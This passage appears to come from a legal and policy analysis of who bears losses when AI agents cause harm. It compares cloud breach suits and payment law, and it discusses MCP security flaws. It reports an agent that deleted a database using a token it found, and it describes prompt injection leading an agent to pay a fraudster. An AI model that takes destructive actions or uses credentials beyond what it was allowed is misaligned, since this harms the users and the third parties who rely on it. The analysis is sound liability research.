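Railway's API worked as intended when it received a valid token and a valid request and carried the request out. IMDA's expert group raised this as a harder case than a faulty tool, asking whether the provider of a tool that worked as designed owed further safeguards against a misbehaving agent.

A tool provider has good reasons to carry out valid deletion requests without second-guessing them. It can't see what the user asked for, so it can't tell a mistaken deletion from an intended one. Companies also build automated processes that assume valid requests will run, and second-guessing those requests would break the processes. Some customers need a deletion to be final. One Hacker News commenter complained about companies that merely hide personal data after a person has exercised a legal right to have it erased. The Daily WTF compares an API to a table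 saw, which is dangerous but safe when used correctly.

A 48-hour delay before deletion protects users without requiring the provider to guess anyone's intentions. It also helps when a tired employee deletes the wrong volume, which Railway had evidently foreseen when it built the delay into its dashboard. Railway also knew that agents were using its services and encouraged it, and a provider that does so can hardly treat their typical mistakes as unforeseeable. Crane noted that the company had promoted its MCP server the day before the deletion. By November, Railway was offering to set up coding agents with a single command that left them "signed in as you".

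This supports asking hosting companies for a limited set of safeguards, including a way to undo rare and destructive actions and credentials scoped to common tasks, but not asking them to judge whether each request is wise. The case is weaker for a volunteer who publishes a free tool and has no servers for storing backups.

A safer way for agents to access a service is useful only if they can't use an older one instead. Railway's MCP server uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user pick which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. PocketOS's agent didn't need the server, because the token it found worked directly on the API.

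### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

A similar disagreement arose over the Model Context Protocol itself. Anthropic created the protocol and supplies official software kits that developers use to build it into their products. An application can connect to tools on other companies' servers or start a tool on the user's machine. To start a local tool, the kit runs a command from the application's configuration.

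In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that the kits run any command in the configuration without checking it. An outsider who can influence the configuration can therefore run commands on that machine. OX Security said it had done this on six live platforms, and it listed ten high or critical vulnerabilities in products built with the kits. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is much less certain than these demonstrations, because a product that uses a kit is at risk only if it lets outside input reach the configuration.

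OX wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits to approved commands, so that one change would protect every product that adopted it. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", and said that developers who use the kits are responsible for checking the input.

The best available defence of that position comes from a software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The developer argued that the component exists to start programs, so running a command is its normal function. The developer added that a list of approved commands would not stop a malicious tool, because its author could put the harmful code in the tool itself, and thought that marketplaces should keep malicious tools out.

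This argument is convincing for malicious tools but less so for the other weaknesses OX described. In some products, an outsider could alter the configuration through a web page without getting anyone to install a tool. A restriction in the kit might have blocked some of those attacks, but probably not all, since OX found a way round the list of approved commands that one product already had. Each product's developer knows which inputs outsiders can reach, so it has to do part of the checking. But Anthropic could predict that many developers would forget these checks, and a safer default would have barely inconvenienced the careful ones, who could have switched it off.

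Individual projects made the first fixes. When OX published its findings, it listed LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched and most of the other affected products only as reported. The protocol's governance had moved to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the kits. A new version of the protocol came out in July 2026. Products built on older kits do not become safer until their developers update them, so users still depend on each developer's checks.

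### Who vets the listed tools

Users find many tools through directories, also called registries or marketplaces. OX, which sells security products, sent 11 MCP registries a harmless test package designed to behave like a malicious tool, and nine accepted it. The test doesn't measure how many malicious tools the registries contain, but it shows that a listing is often weak evidence that anyone has examined the tool.

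Some directories do more than others, but the limited reviews by Anthropic and OpenAI leave much of the risk with the user. Cursor lists extension trust among the things its customers must configure. Snowflake tells users of its coding agent to vet plugins and MCP servers themselves by reading what each one contains, and to "pin" each one to a specific version so that it can't change unnoticed.

A company with a security team can follow this advice, but the bookkeeper can't assess a tool by reading its code. Pinning also delays security fixes until the user moves to a newer version, and it works only for software the user installs. If a tool runs on its publisher's server, the publisher can change what it does after the directory has approved it, and the user's copy of the listing will look the same.

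The directory's operator is better placed to handle much of this. It can check a publisher's identity, review a tool again when it changes, and remove a tool for everyone when one user reports a problem. One review can serve thousands of users, most of whom would probably not do their own. However, reviews cost money, and an operator that disclaims responsibility for the tools it lists can save that money by skipping them, while users bear most of the losses from a bad tool.

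## Cloud shared responsibility and the breach suits that tested it

The argument over who is responsible for a customer's mistakes predates agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, divide security duties with their customers under a model called shared responsibility. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures whatever it configures. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud.

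How security work is divided between the cloud provider and the customer depends on the type of service. A customer who rents a virtual server, a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer, has to update its operating system and set up its firewall. With managed storage, the provider does most of that work, and the customer mainly decides who can open the files. With finished software, such as online email, the provider also writes and maintains the application.

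| Job | Virtual server | Managed storage | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machines and network hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system updates | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application code | Customer | Customer, for any application it connects | Provider |
| Accounts and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Choice of what data to store | Customer | Customer | Customer |

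The shared responsibility model divides security work between the cloud provider and the customer, but it doesn't settle who should pay when a customer makes a mistake that the provider's product made easy. Providers' contracts usually cap their liability, even for failures in their own share of the work. The people whose data a customer stores have agreed to neither the model nor the contract. After two large breaches, such people sued the providers as well as the customers.

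### Capital One's firewall

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada who held or had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank kept the data in AWS storage, but Thompson reached it without breaking into Amazon's infrastructure. She sent requests to a firewall that Capital One ran on a virtual server to protect its web applications. The bank had misconfigured the firewall so that it would forward requests to addresses only the server should reach.

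One of those addresses belonged to Amazon's metadata service, which provides a virtual server with information about itself and temporary credentials for the role the customer has assigned it. Thompson got the firewall to request those credentials and return them to her. Capital One had allowed that role to list and read the company's stored files, which a firewall has little reason to do. She could then copy the files with ordinary commands.

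Capital One learned of the breach in July, when a stranger emailed to say that someone had posted its data on a code-sharing site. The stolen files included about 140,000 American Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. Other AWS customers had the same weakness. According to US prosecutors, Thompson had built a tool to scan for misconfigured AWS accounts and downloaded data from more than 30 organisations. A jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022.

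Amazon responded that AWS had "functioned as designed" and that the intruder had come in through a misconfigured application, not the underlying infrastructure. This was accurate. The metadata service had answered a valid request from the server it was meant to serve, just as Railway's API later carried out a valid request to delete PocketOS's database.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in August 2019 that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is reasonable to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker shares responsibility. Amazon's head of cloud security replied that Capital One's firewall error caused the breach, and that permissions probably broader than the bank intended made it worse.

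Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They pointed out that Google's and Microsoft's metadata services already rejected requests that lacked a special header, which is an extra line in the request. An attacker who can choose only the request's address can't add that line. This is better evidence against Amazon than the number of victims, because it shows that a simple improvement was available. Many customers can make the same mistake even with a product that nobody could reasonably improve. The commission announced no action against Amazon.

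The banking regulator acted only against the bank. In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the problems. The regulator also faulted the bank's internal audit for missing weaknesses. A bank therefore has to answer to its regulator for how it uses the cloud, however much blame a court might assign to the provider.

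Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon. In September 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed, including negligence claims against both companies. Amazon argued that its service had worked as designed, but it remained a defendant. The judge never had to decide whether the customers' allegations were true, because the case settled. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, or about $2 for each of the roughly 98 million people covered. The settlement also ended the claims against Amazon, and the court approved it in September 2022.

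In November 2019 Amazon released a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to get a session token with one kind of request and present it with the next. An attacker who tricks a firewall into forwarding a simple request usually can't make it do both. But the old version stayed on by default, and customers had to choose to enforce the new one. Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, reported in 2022 that 93% of the AWS virtual servers it examined did not enforce the new version.

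Amazon began making the new version of its metadata service the default for some ways of launching a server in 2023, and for newly released server types from mid-2024. In April 2023 it also began blocking public access to new storage by default, after years in which customers had accidentally left files open to anyone. Amazon had reason to move slowly on the metadata service, because enforcing the new version would have broken customers' existing programs. But that reason applied much less to new servers, and a customer who launched one in 2022 without reading about the change still got the version that Thompson had exploited.

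### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other businesses. Between about April and June 2024, thieves logged in to its customers' accounts and copied data. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated and found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems. They had used usernames and passwords that malware had stolen from the computers of customers' employees and contractors, in some cases as early as 2020. The passwords still worked, and the accounts did not require multi-factor authentication or restrict which networks people could sign in from.

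Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. Later reports often treat this as a count of confirmed victims. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) gives the figure as "at least 165" organisations, including Ticketmaster, which lost 560 million customer records. Bloomberg Law's *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' complaint as alleging "as many as" 165, which is closer to what Mandiant reported. One of the hackers, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in 2026 and faces up to 32 years in prison, according to Antipov's *26-летнему хакеру грозит до 32 лет тюрьмы за один из крупнейших взломов* (2026).

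Snowflake's defence closely followed the shared responsibility model. The company said its platform had not been compromised and that clients were responsible for controls such as multi-factor authentication, teiss reported. According to BTW Media, Snowflake told investors in its annual report that it secures the platform while customers choose and configure their own controls, and it attributed the thefts to customers who had not met those obligations. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site for compliance staff, also places the failure "entirely on the customer side".

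Snowflake had made it difficult for customers to require multi-factor authentication. It was available, but individual users had to enrol themselves. Only in July 2024, after the thefts, did Snowflake announce that administrators could make it mandatory for everyone in an account. Before that, a company that wanted all its users covered had to chase each employee and contractor, or route sign-ins through a separate identity system. Customers could still have done more, such as changing old passwords or limiting sign-ins to their own networks. However, a provider can hardly say that a control is entirely the customer's responsibility if the product doesn't let the customer enforce it.

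Snowflake also knew more than any single customer because, as BTW Media notes, it could see patterns across all its accounts. BTW Media argues that a provider that sees many valuable accounts protected only by a password has offered security features without making the accounts secure. A customer might not have known that one careless contractor had a weak login, but Snowflake could have counted such logins across its platform.

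In September 2024, Snowflake announced that multi-factor authentication would be on by default for human users in accounts created from October. It later announced plans to end password-only sign-ins for existing accounts. The September change did not apply to "service users", the logins that programs use, so it does little to protect the stored keys agents rely on.

### The litigation in Montana

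People whose data had been stolen sued Snowflake, its customers or both in courts across the United States. In October 2024, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups related federal cases, sent them to Chief Judge Brian Morris in Montana, where Snowflake has its principal executive office. The panel's *Transfer Order* covered 45 suits in eight districts, which alleged thefts affecting more than 500 million people. At least 20 suits, including some the panel had yet to transfer, named both Snowflake and one of its customers.

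Snowflake opposed the grouping. It argued that there were many separate breaches, each involving one client's login, so the issues specific to each client would outweigh the common ones. AT&T and Neiman Marcus, two of the customers, supported putting Snowflake and its clients in a single proceeding. These positions fit the parties' interests, because Snowflake has little part in a case about one company's password but is central to the question of why so many accounts lacked the same protection.

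The panel sided with those who wanted the cases grouped, noting "unresolved questions" about the limits of Snowflake's shared responsibility model and how the company had put it into practice. The panel can't answer those questions because it decides only where the cases should be heard. But its order shows that a provider can't settle the extent of its duties to outsiders just by publishing a model that describes them.

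Judge Morris ruled on the motions to dismiss in late October 2025. A list of court documents published by Mealey's shows separate orders for three groups of plaintiffs: consumers, financial institutions, and people connected with the Los Angeles school district. He found that the consumers had standing, meaning they had adequately alleged an injury that a court could remedy. Negligence and other claims went ahead against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the online lender LendingTree, according to *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025). The surviving claims included some under Californian, Montanan and Massachusetts privacy and consumer protection statutes, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that the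 motions to dismiss the claims of the financial institutions and the Los Angeles parents and students also largely failed.

The most important issue for agents is whether Snowflake owed any duty to people who had dealt only with its customers. According to a later suit by Snowflake's shareholders, the company argued that it did not, and the court rejected the argument. This is one litigant's summary, though it is consistent with the court letting the negligence claims proceed. Whether a duty exists is generally a legal question for the judge, so letting such a claim proceed is stronger evidence of duty than of fault. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Snowflake was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses.

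The plaintiffs' theory also divides the blame. Bloomberg Law reports that they told the court the breach could have been averted if Snowflake's clients had used multi-factor authentication. That allegation counts against a customer that didn't turn it on, and also against Snowflake if Snowflake should have required it. A person whose data leaked can sue both at the start of a case.

So far, the known payments have come from Snowflake's customers. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that Judge Morris gave final approval to settlements of $10 million from Advance Auto Parts and $3.5 million from Neiman Marcus. In December 2025, he granted a joint request from Snowflake and the Advance Auto plaintiffs to dismiss the claims against Snowflake with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again (US District Court for the District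 of Montana, *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). The Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake ended the same way on the same day.

AT&T had agreed to pay $177 million to settle a Texas case over two breaches, including $28 million for the records taken from Snowflake. That settlement was the main reason the Montana claims against AT&T were paused, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Remand* (2025).

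LendingTree tried to send its customers' claims to private arbitration. Judge Morris refused because the company had not given people enough notice of the clause in its terms of use. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the federal appeals court agreed, finding that the websites' design had prevented "mutual assent" to the terms. The ruling is relevant to agent vendors because they also rely on arbitration clauses in standard terms, though less so when the customer is a business that created an account and clearly clicked to accept.

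Courts have also made cloud customers disclose their own breach investigations. In an order described in Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*, the judge made Ticketmaster hand over material about its investigation of the theft and its spending on security, and fined it $5,000 for how it handled requests for that material. A court had earlier ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its breach. A firm that investigates its own agent's mistake can't assume the results will stay private if an injured third party sues.

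In May 2026, a shareholder filed a proposed class action against Snowflake in California. The complaint alleges that the company's systems made it harder for customers to adopt key security measures, and that the company gave investors the false impression that customers were handling security. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, found the suit late and unfocused, and noted that the weaknesses behind the thefts seem to have been in the customers' own arrangements. The suit may well fail, but it treats shared responsibility as a claim Snowflake made to investors. A company that blames its customers for a loss may have to explain what it knew about their ability to prevent it.

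### MOVEit and Accellion

In May 2023, a criminal group exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product that businesses use to exchange large files. The thefts eventually affected more than 2,000 organisations. Unlike in the Amazon and Snowflake cases, the thieves got in through a flaw in the vendor's own code, and customers could not have installed a fix beforehand because there wasn't one.

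People injured by the MOVEit data breach sued Progress Software, which made the product, and many of the businesses that had used it. In July 2025, the federal court in Massachusetts allowed negligence and contract claims against Progress to proceed but dismissed some claims under state statutes (MLex, 2025). *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* (Grande, 2025) reports that negligence and several other claims also went ahead against four groups of users, which the court was treating as test cases for the rest.

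The users therefore stayed in the case even though the flaw was in someone else's product. Users still decide how much personal data to put on a file server, how long to leave it there, and whether to watch for unusual downloads. A firm whose agent leaks its clients' records could face similar claims because it chose to give the agent access to those records, even if it had no way to prevent the model's mistake.

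The Accellion case arose after attackers broke into the company's ageing file-transfer product in late 2020 and early 2021. The plaintiffs were people whose information Accellion's customers had stored on it, and most had probably never heard of the company. On 28 October 2024, a federal court in California again refused to dismiss their negligence claim. According to Inside Class Actions (2024), a blog on class action law, Accellion had argued that it had no "special relationship" with the plaintiffs and so owed them no duty. The court explained that Californian courts consider four factors when deciding whether such a relationship exists: whether one party depends on the other, whether the other has control, whether the duty would extend only to a limited community, and whether the party owing it benefits from the relationship.

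Three of these factors could help someone whose private details an agent has published. That person depends on the developer to make the agent safe, has no control over it, and is part of the reason customers pay for an agent that can handle correspondence. The limited community factor is harder to meet, because a file server holds the records of a definite set of people, while an agent that reads email and browses the web could affect almost anyone. A court might limit the duty to people whose data the customer deliberately gave the agent, which would cover the firm's clients but perhaps not a stranger the agent emailed by mistake.

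Other vendors contest any such duty. In a case brought by the bankrupt cryptocurrency lender Celsius in the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, Cloudflare argued that it owed Celsius no duty because the two had no contract or direct relationship. It relied on a general rule in New York law that nobody has to protect others from harm by third parties. Exceptions apply when a defendant actually controls the wrongdoer or has a special relationship with the victim that requires protection.

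### What the rulings establish

A refusal to dismiss one of these cases only lets the claims proceed, as the ruling in Delta's suit against CrowdStrike did, although news reports often make it sound like a finding against the company. A settlement establishes even less about fault, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial it expects to win.

| Outcome | Status | What it means for the vendor's share |
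|---|---|---|
| Capital One's $80 million penalty | Decided by a regulator | The bank managed its own risks badly; no finding on Amazon |
| Negligence claims against Capital One and Amazon | Allowed to proceed, then settled | A service that works as designed can still face a negligence claim |
| Claims against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and LendingTree | Allowed to proceed | Provider and customer can be defendants together; no finding of fault |
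| LendingTree's arbitration clause | Decided, and upheld on appeal | Nothing about Snowflake's duties |
| Advance Auto and Neiman Marcus claims | Settled by the customers | No finding on who was at fault |
| Claims against Progress and MOVEit users | Partly dismissed, partly allowed to proceed | Users can face claims over a flaw in the vendor's code |
| Claim against Accellion | Allowed to proceed | A vendor may owe a duty to people it never dealt with, under Californian law |

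In none of these cases did a court divide fault by percentage between a provider and its customer, so neither agent developers nor injured people can cite them to settle whether a customer's configuration error excuses the provider. The cases do show that a provider can't count on getting out of a third party's lawsuit early by calling a security task the customer's job.

The suits against Snowflake are much less useful for understanding losses that fall on the customer itself, because almost all the plaintiffs were outsiders whom the provider's contract did not bind. If an agent wipes a firm's own database or sends its money to a fraudster, the firm has to overcome the liability cap it accepted. Delta's suit against CrowdStrike is a better guide to that problem.

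### How well the cloud line fits agents

Some of an agent's risks fit the cloud model closely. The user chooses which accounts to connect and what each login permits, much as Capital One chose what its firewall's role could read. PocketOS's all-purpose token was a similar mistake.

Wyden's argument also applies well to agent developers, who can see the same mistakes recurring across many customers, just as Snowflake could see how many accounts relied on a password. When testers approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, or half of a product's users write rules to get rid of its prompts, the product is at least part of the cause. The changes at Amazon and Snowflake suggest that a provider can often fix such a problem once it decides to, and that an opt-in fix will leave many customers unprotected for years.

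The Capital One breach is the closest match to prompt injection. An outsider sent a request to the company's firewall, which used its own legitimate credentials to carry it out. Security engineers call a program that is tricked this way a "confused deputy". An agent that reads a fraudster's email and pays the fraudster's account is one too.

But Capital One ran the firewall and had misconfigured it, and Amazon only answered the firewall's request. In the bookkeeper's case, the confused component is the vendor's own model. The bookkeeper supplied an honest instruction and an ordinary login, and the model chose the fraudulent account number. A storage service sends files to anyone who presents a valid request, and the customer's settings determine which requests are valid. An agent turns a loose instruction into a particular action, so it can cause harm even when the customer has configured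 everything correctly.

Applying the cloud model consistently to agents would make the provider responsible for securing the parts it builds and runs, including the AI model, the software around it and any automated check on the agent's actions. A vendor that cites shared responsibility to make users answerable for everything the agent does is ignoring its own responsibilities under the cloud model.

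The vendor can fairly reply that the user's instruction partly determines the action. A vague instruction, like the request to delete old test files that didn't mention a colleague's, is somewhat like a badly chosen configuration setting. But a setting has a documented effect that the customer can test, and a storage permission that denies access to outsiders today will still deny it tomorrow. The same instruction to an agent can produce a safe action on one run and a harmful one on the next. The vendor can also switch to a newer model, and the agent may then behave differently even though the customer has changed nothing. This makes it much harder to say that customers accepted the consequences of what they configured.

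The comparison with MOVEit has a similar limit. Attackers got into MOVEit by sending text that its database treated as commands, which resembles prompt injection. Programmers can reliably prevent such database attacks by passing commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to keep the two apart. An injured person could accuse Progress of omitting a standard precaution. An agent developer facing the same accusation could truthfully say that no complete precaution exists, but it would then have to explain why it let the agent act on text from strangers without limiting its actions more tightly.

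The breach suits also all involved criminals. Cloudflare argued that companies have no general duty to protect people from others' wrongdoing. A defendant can make that argument whenever a thief caused the harm, and an agent developer could make it in some cases of prompt injection. It doesn't help when an agent deletes the wrong database by itself, because no third party has done anything wrong. The plaintiff's complaint would be about the behavior of the developer's own product, and courts are generally more willing to find a duty there. Developers may therefore face more liability for an agent's unprompted errors than the cloud cases suggest.

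Responsibility for an agent should be divided according to where it runs, just as the division between a cloud provider and its customer depends on the service. Cowork, whose code runs on Anthropic's servers, resembles finished software, while OpenClaw is closer to a program that a customer installs on a rented server. In both cases, however, a model that neither the user nor the tool provider built chooses the actions.

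Approval prompts give agent vendors an argument that cloud companies never had. An agent can show the bookkeeper a payment and wait for approval, whereas Amazon did not ask Capital One to approve each request for its files. The vendor can then argue that the user agreed to that particular payment, not just to a general division of duties. The argument is weaker if the prompt left out the account number, and the vendor can't make it at all if its own classifier approved the payment instead. A bookkeeper who saw the payment and approved it is in much the same position as a bank customer who confirms a transfer to a fraudster.

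## How payment law divides losses from mistaken and fraudulent approvals

Banks faced a version of the bookkeeper's problem long before agents existed. A bank designs how customers approve payments, and some customers approve a payment to a fraudster or lose control of a password. Lawmakers have settled many of the resulting disputes in advance, with rules that a bank's standard terms mostly can't override. The customer's share of a loss can be anything from nothing to the whole sum, depending on the country, the type of customer and how the money left the account.

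### American consumers and the reporting deadline

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, bases a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers on how quickly they report the problem. The current eCFR text, *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, caps the loss at $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is missing. After that the limit rises to $500, although the bank can charge more than $50 only for transfers that a prompt report would have stopped. A consumer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose everything taken between the end of that period and the report.

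If a thief takes $10,000 with a stolen card and the consumer reports it in time, the consumer loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. Carelessness doesn't increase the consumer's share, even if they wrote the PIN on the card, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. The bank can't increase that share by contract either. Basing liability on the reporting date avoids arguments about how careful the consumer was, and the date is much easier to prove.

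The protection depends on who started the transfer. The eCFR defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who personally sends $10,000 to a fraudster therefore bears the whole loss. But if the fraudster tricks the consumer into revealing a login and then makes the transfer, it still counts as unauthorised, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains. The losses of two people deceived by the same phone call can therefore differ by $9,950, depending on whether they revealed a code or made the payment themselves.

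### American businesses and the bank's security procedure

Because the bookkeeper's firm isn't a consumer, its bank transfers in the United States would come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states have enacted. The bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, but it can shift the whole loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith and in line with the customer's written instructions. The customer can then shift the loss back only by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own staff, systems or information. Either the bank or the firm therefore bears all $10,000. A business that is owed a refund but was slow to report the unauthorised payment loses only the interest on the refund.

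A procedure can be reasonable without being the best available. Judges consider the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks do. The official commentary puts the burden of offering a reasonable procedure on banks because they are "in the best position to evaluate the efficacy of procedures". Agent developers are likewise in the best position to evaluate how well their approval prompts work.

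In the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves had used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to order $588,851 in withdrawals over seven days from Patco, a small construction company in Maine. The bank's software gave these payments risk scores of 563 to 790 out of 1,000, when Patco's usual scores were between 10 and 214, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called Patco. A high score only triggered the security questions, which the bank already asked for every payment over $1, so high-risk payments got the same check as the weekly payroll.

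The appeals court held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It objected to the constant questions mainly because they gave malware more chances to record the answers, which is a different problem from approval fatigue. But an agent developer makes the same design mistake if its software has evidence that an action is unusually risky and still shows the user the same prompt as for listing the files in a folder.

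The bank's contract, much like an agent vendor's terms, disclaimed responsibility for Patco's use of online banking and limited the bank's liability to gross negligence and six months' fees. Article 4A generally prevents the parties from changing its rules by agreement, so these terms could not decide the matter. The court sent the case back rather than giving Patco an outright win, left open what duties a business has when its bank's procedure is unreasonable, and suggested that the parties settle.

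The Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) had the opposite result. The customer, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, had declined "dual control", in which a second employee approves each payment from a separate login, and had signed a waiver. It later read about a scam and asked whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. The bank replied that it couldn't block only those and again recommended dual control. The company still declined, saying that one person was often alone in the office. Four months later, thieves used a virus to capture an employee's login and sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

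The court left the whole loss with Choice only after checking whether dual control would have suited the company. One employee could have entered a payment in the morning and another approved it in the afternoon, and the person who was often alone wasn't authorised to make payments. The court rejected the argument that a bank must have someone review every payment, since BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking accounts.

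A user who disables Codex's sandbox despite a clear warning is in a similar position to Choice. The comparison is weaker for a user who never found a protective setting. Patco said it had never seen the bank's email alert option, which was several clicks deep in a preferences page, and the court left that dispute unresolved.

In both cases the thieves impersonated the customer. But if an employee with authority to pay is deceived by a fraudster's email and sends the money, the payment is authorised, and the firm bears the loss even if the bank's procedure was poor.

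### The British reimbursement rule

Britain treats deceived customers much more generously. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster deceives someone into approving a transfer. The customer's own firm refunds them and recovers half from the firm that received the money. It is reasonable for the receiving firm to share the loss, because it provided the account that the fraudster used. The same order of payment might also suit agents.

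The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It requires refunds of up to £85,000 per claim. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator first set this limit at £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The customer's firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance in ignoring warnings or failing to report the scam promptly, though vulnerable customers have extra protection. On a £10,000 scam with the full excess, the customer loses £100 and each payment firm loses £4,950.

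| Rule | How the 10,000 was lost | Customer bears | Payment firms bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Thief used a stolen card; consumer reported within two business days | $50 | $9,950 |
| Regulation E | Thief used it after those two days; consumer had still not reported | $500 | $9,500 |
| Regulation E | Consumer sent it to a fraudster | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Article 4A | Thief impersonated a business; reasonable procedure | $10,000 | Nothing |
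| Article 4A | Thief impersonated a business; unreasonable procedure | Nothing | $10,000 |
| UK rule | Fraudster deceived the customer into paying | Up to £100 | £4,950 each, with the full excess |
| UK rule | Same, but the customer was grossly negligent | £10,000 | Nothing |

### What the British rule changed

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced the rule and commissioned an evaluation of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of all scam losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) reports a higher rate of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because its figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, such as disputes with a genuine seller. The lower figure better reflects a victim's chance of getting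 money back, though it is an average across firms whose rates ranged from 21% to 94%.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. Unusually bad figures often improve on their own, which may explain some of the difference. But firms told Frontier that the rule prompted or accelerated many of their new controls, such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

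Before the evaluation came out, Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that Britain had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The fall in scams counts against her point about prevention, but the rule was expensive. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, while their total refunds stayed the same because there was less fraud to refund. Frontier subtracts this spending from the £73 million fall in scams to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

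That benefit could disappear if fraudsters moved elsewhere. Losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase was fraud that would otherwise have stayed in Britain, the real reduction was only £34 million, less than the rule cost. However, Frontier expects that fraud would have grown without the rule. The two figures also count scams by different dates. The rule clearly got victims more of their money back, but it is uncertain whether it saved society money overall.

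Neither Frontier nor the PSR found any sign that refunds had made customers less cautious, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed in January 2025, and people who don't know about refunds can't become careless because of them. The rejection rate also reflects how firms apply the exception for careless customers. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground while others rejected none, and firms complained that carelessness was hard to establish.

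### Payments made by agents

These rules all depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is harder to determine when an AI agent made it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a human agent's authority as covering both what the principal asked for and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. If the bookkeeper told a human assistant to pay the printer, the assistant could look up the account number. An assistant who had good reason to believe the forged email might even have been acting within that authority. One who ignored obvious warning signs probably exceeded it, and would be personally liable for doing so. An AI agent has no money to pay with, so this remedy is worthless unless the law makes the developer liable instead.

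Between the customer and the bank, who supplied the login often matters more. Under the CFPB's (2016) commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who lets someone such as a relative use a card is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer notifies the bank. The consumer would bear all $10,000, compared with $50 if a stranger had stolen the card. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents American retail banks, has warned that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes on the same basis. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) goes further, treating it as largely settled that users who hand credentials to a third party, "human or AI", bear the loss unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank breached its own security procedures.

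This conclusion may be too strong when a fraudster has taken control of the agent. The commentary concerns a person who exceeds their authority, and software isn't a person. A bank could reply that the consumer made the transfer using the agent as a tool, which would leave the consumer no better off. But the consumer could argue that the fraudster started the transfer through the agent, much like a fraudster who tricks someone into revealing a password. That argument seems reasonable for prompt injection, but it wouldn't cover an agent's own mistake.

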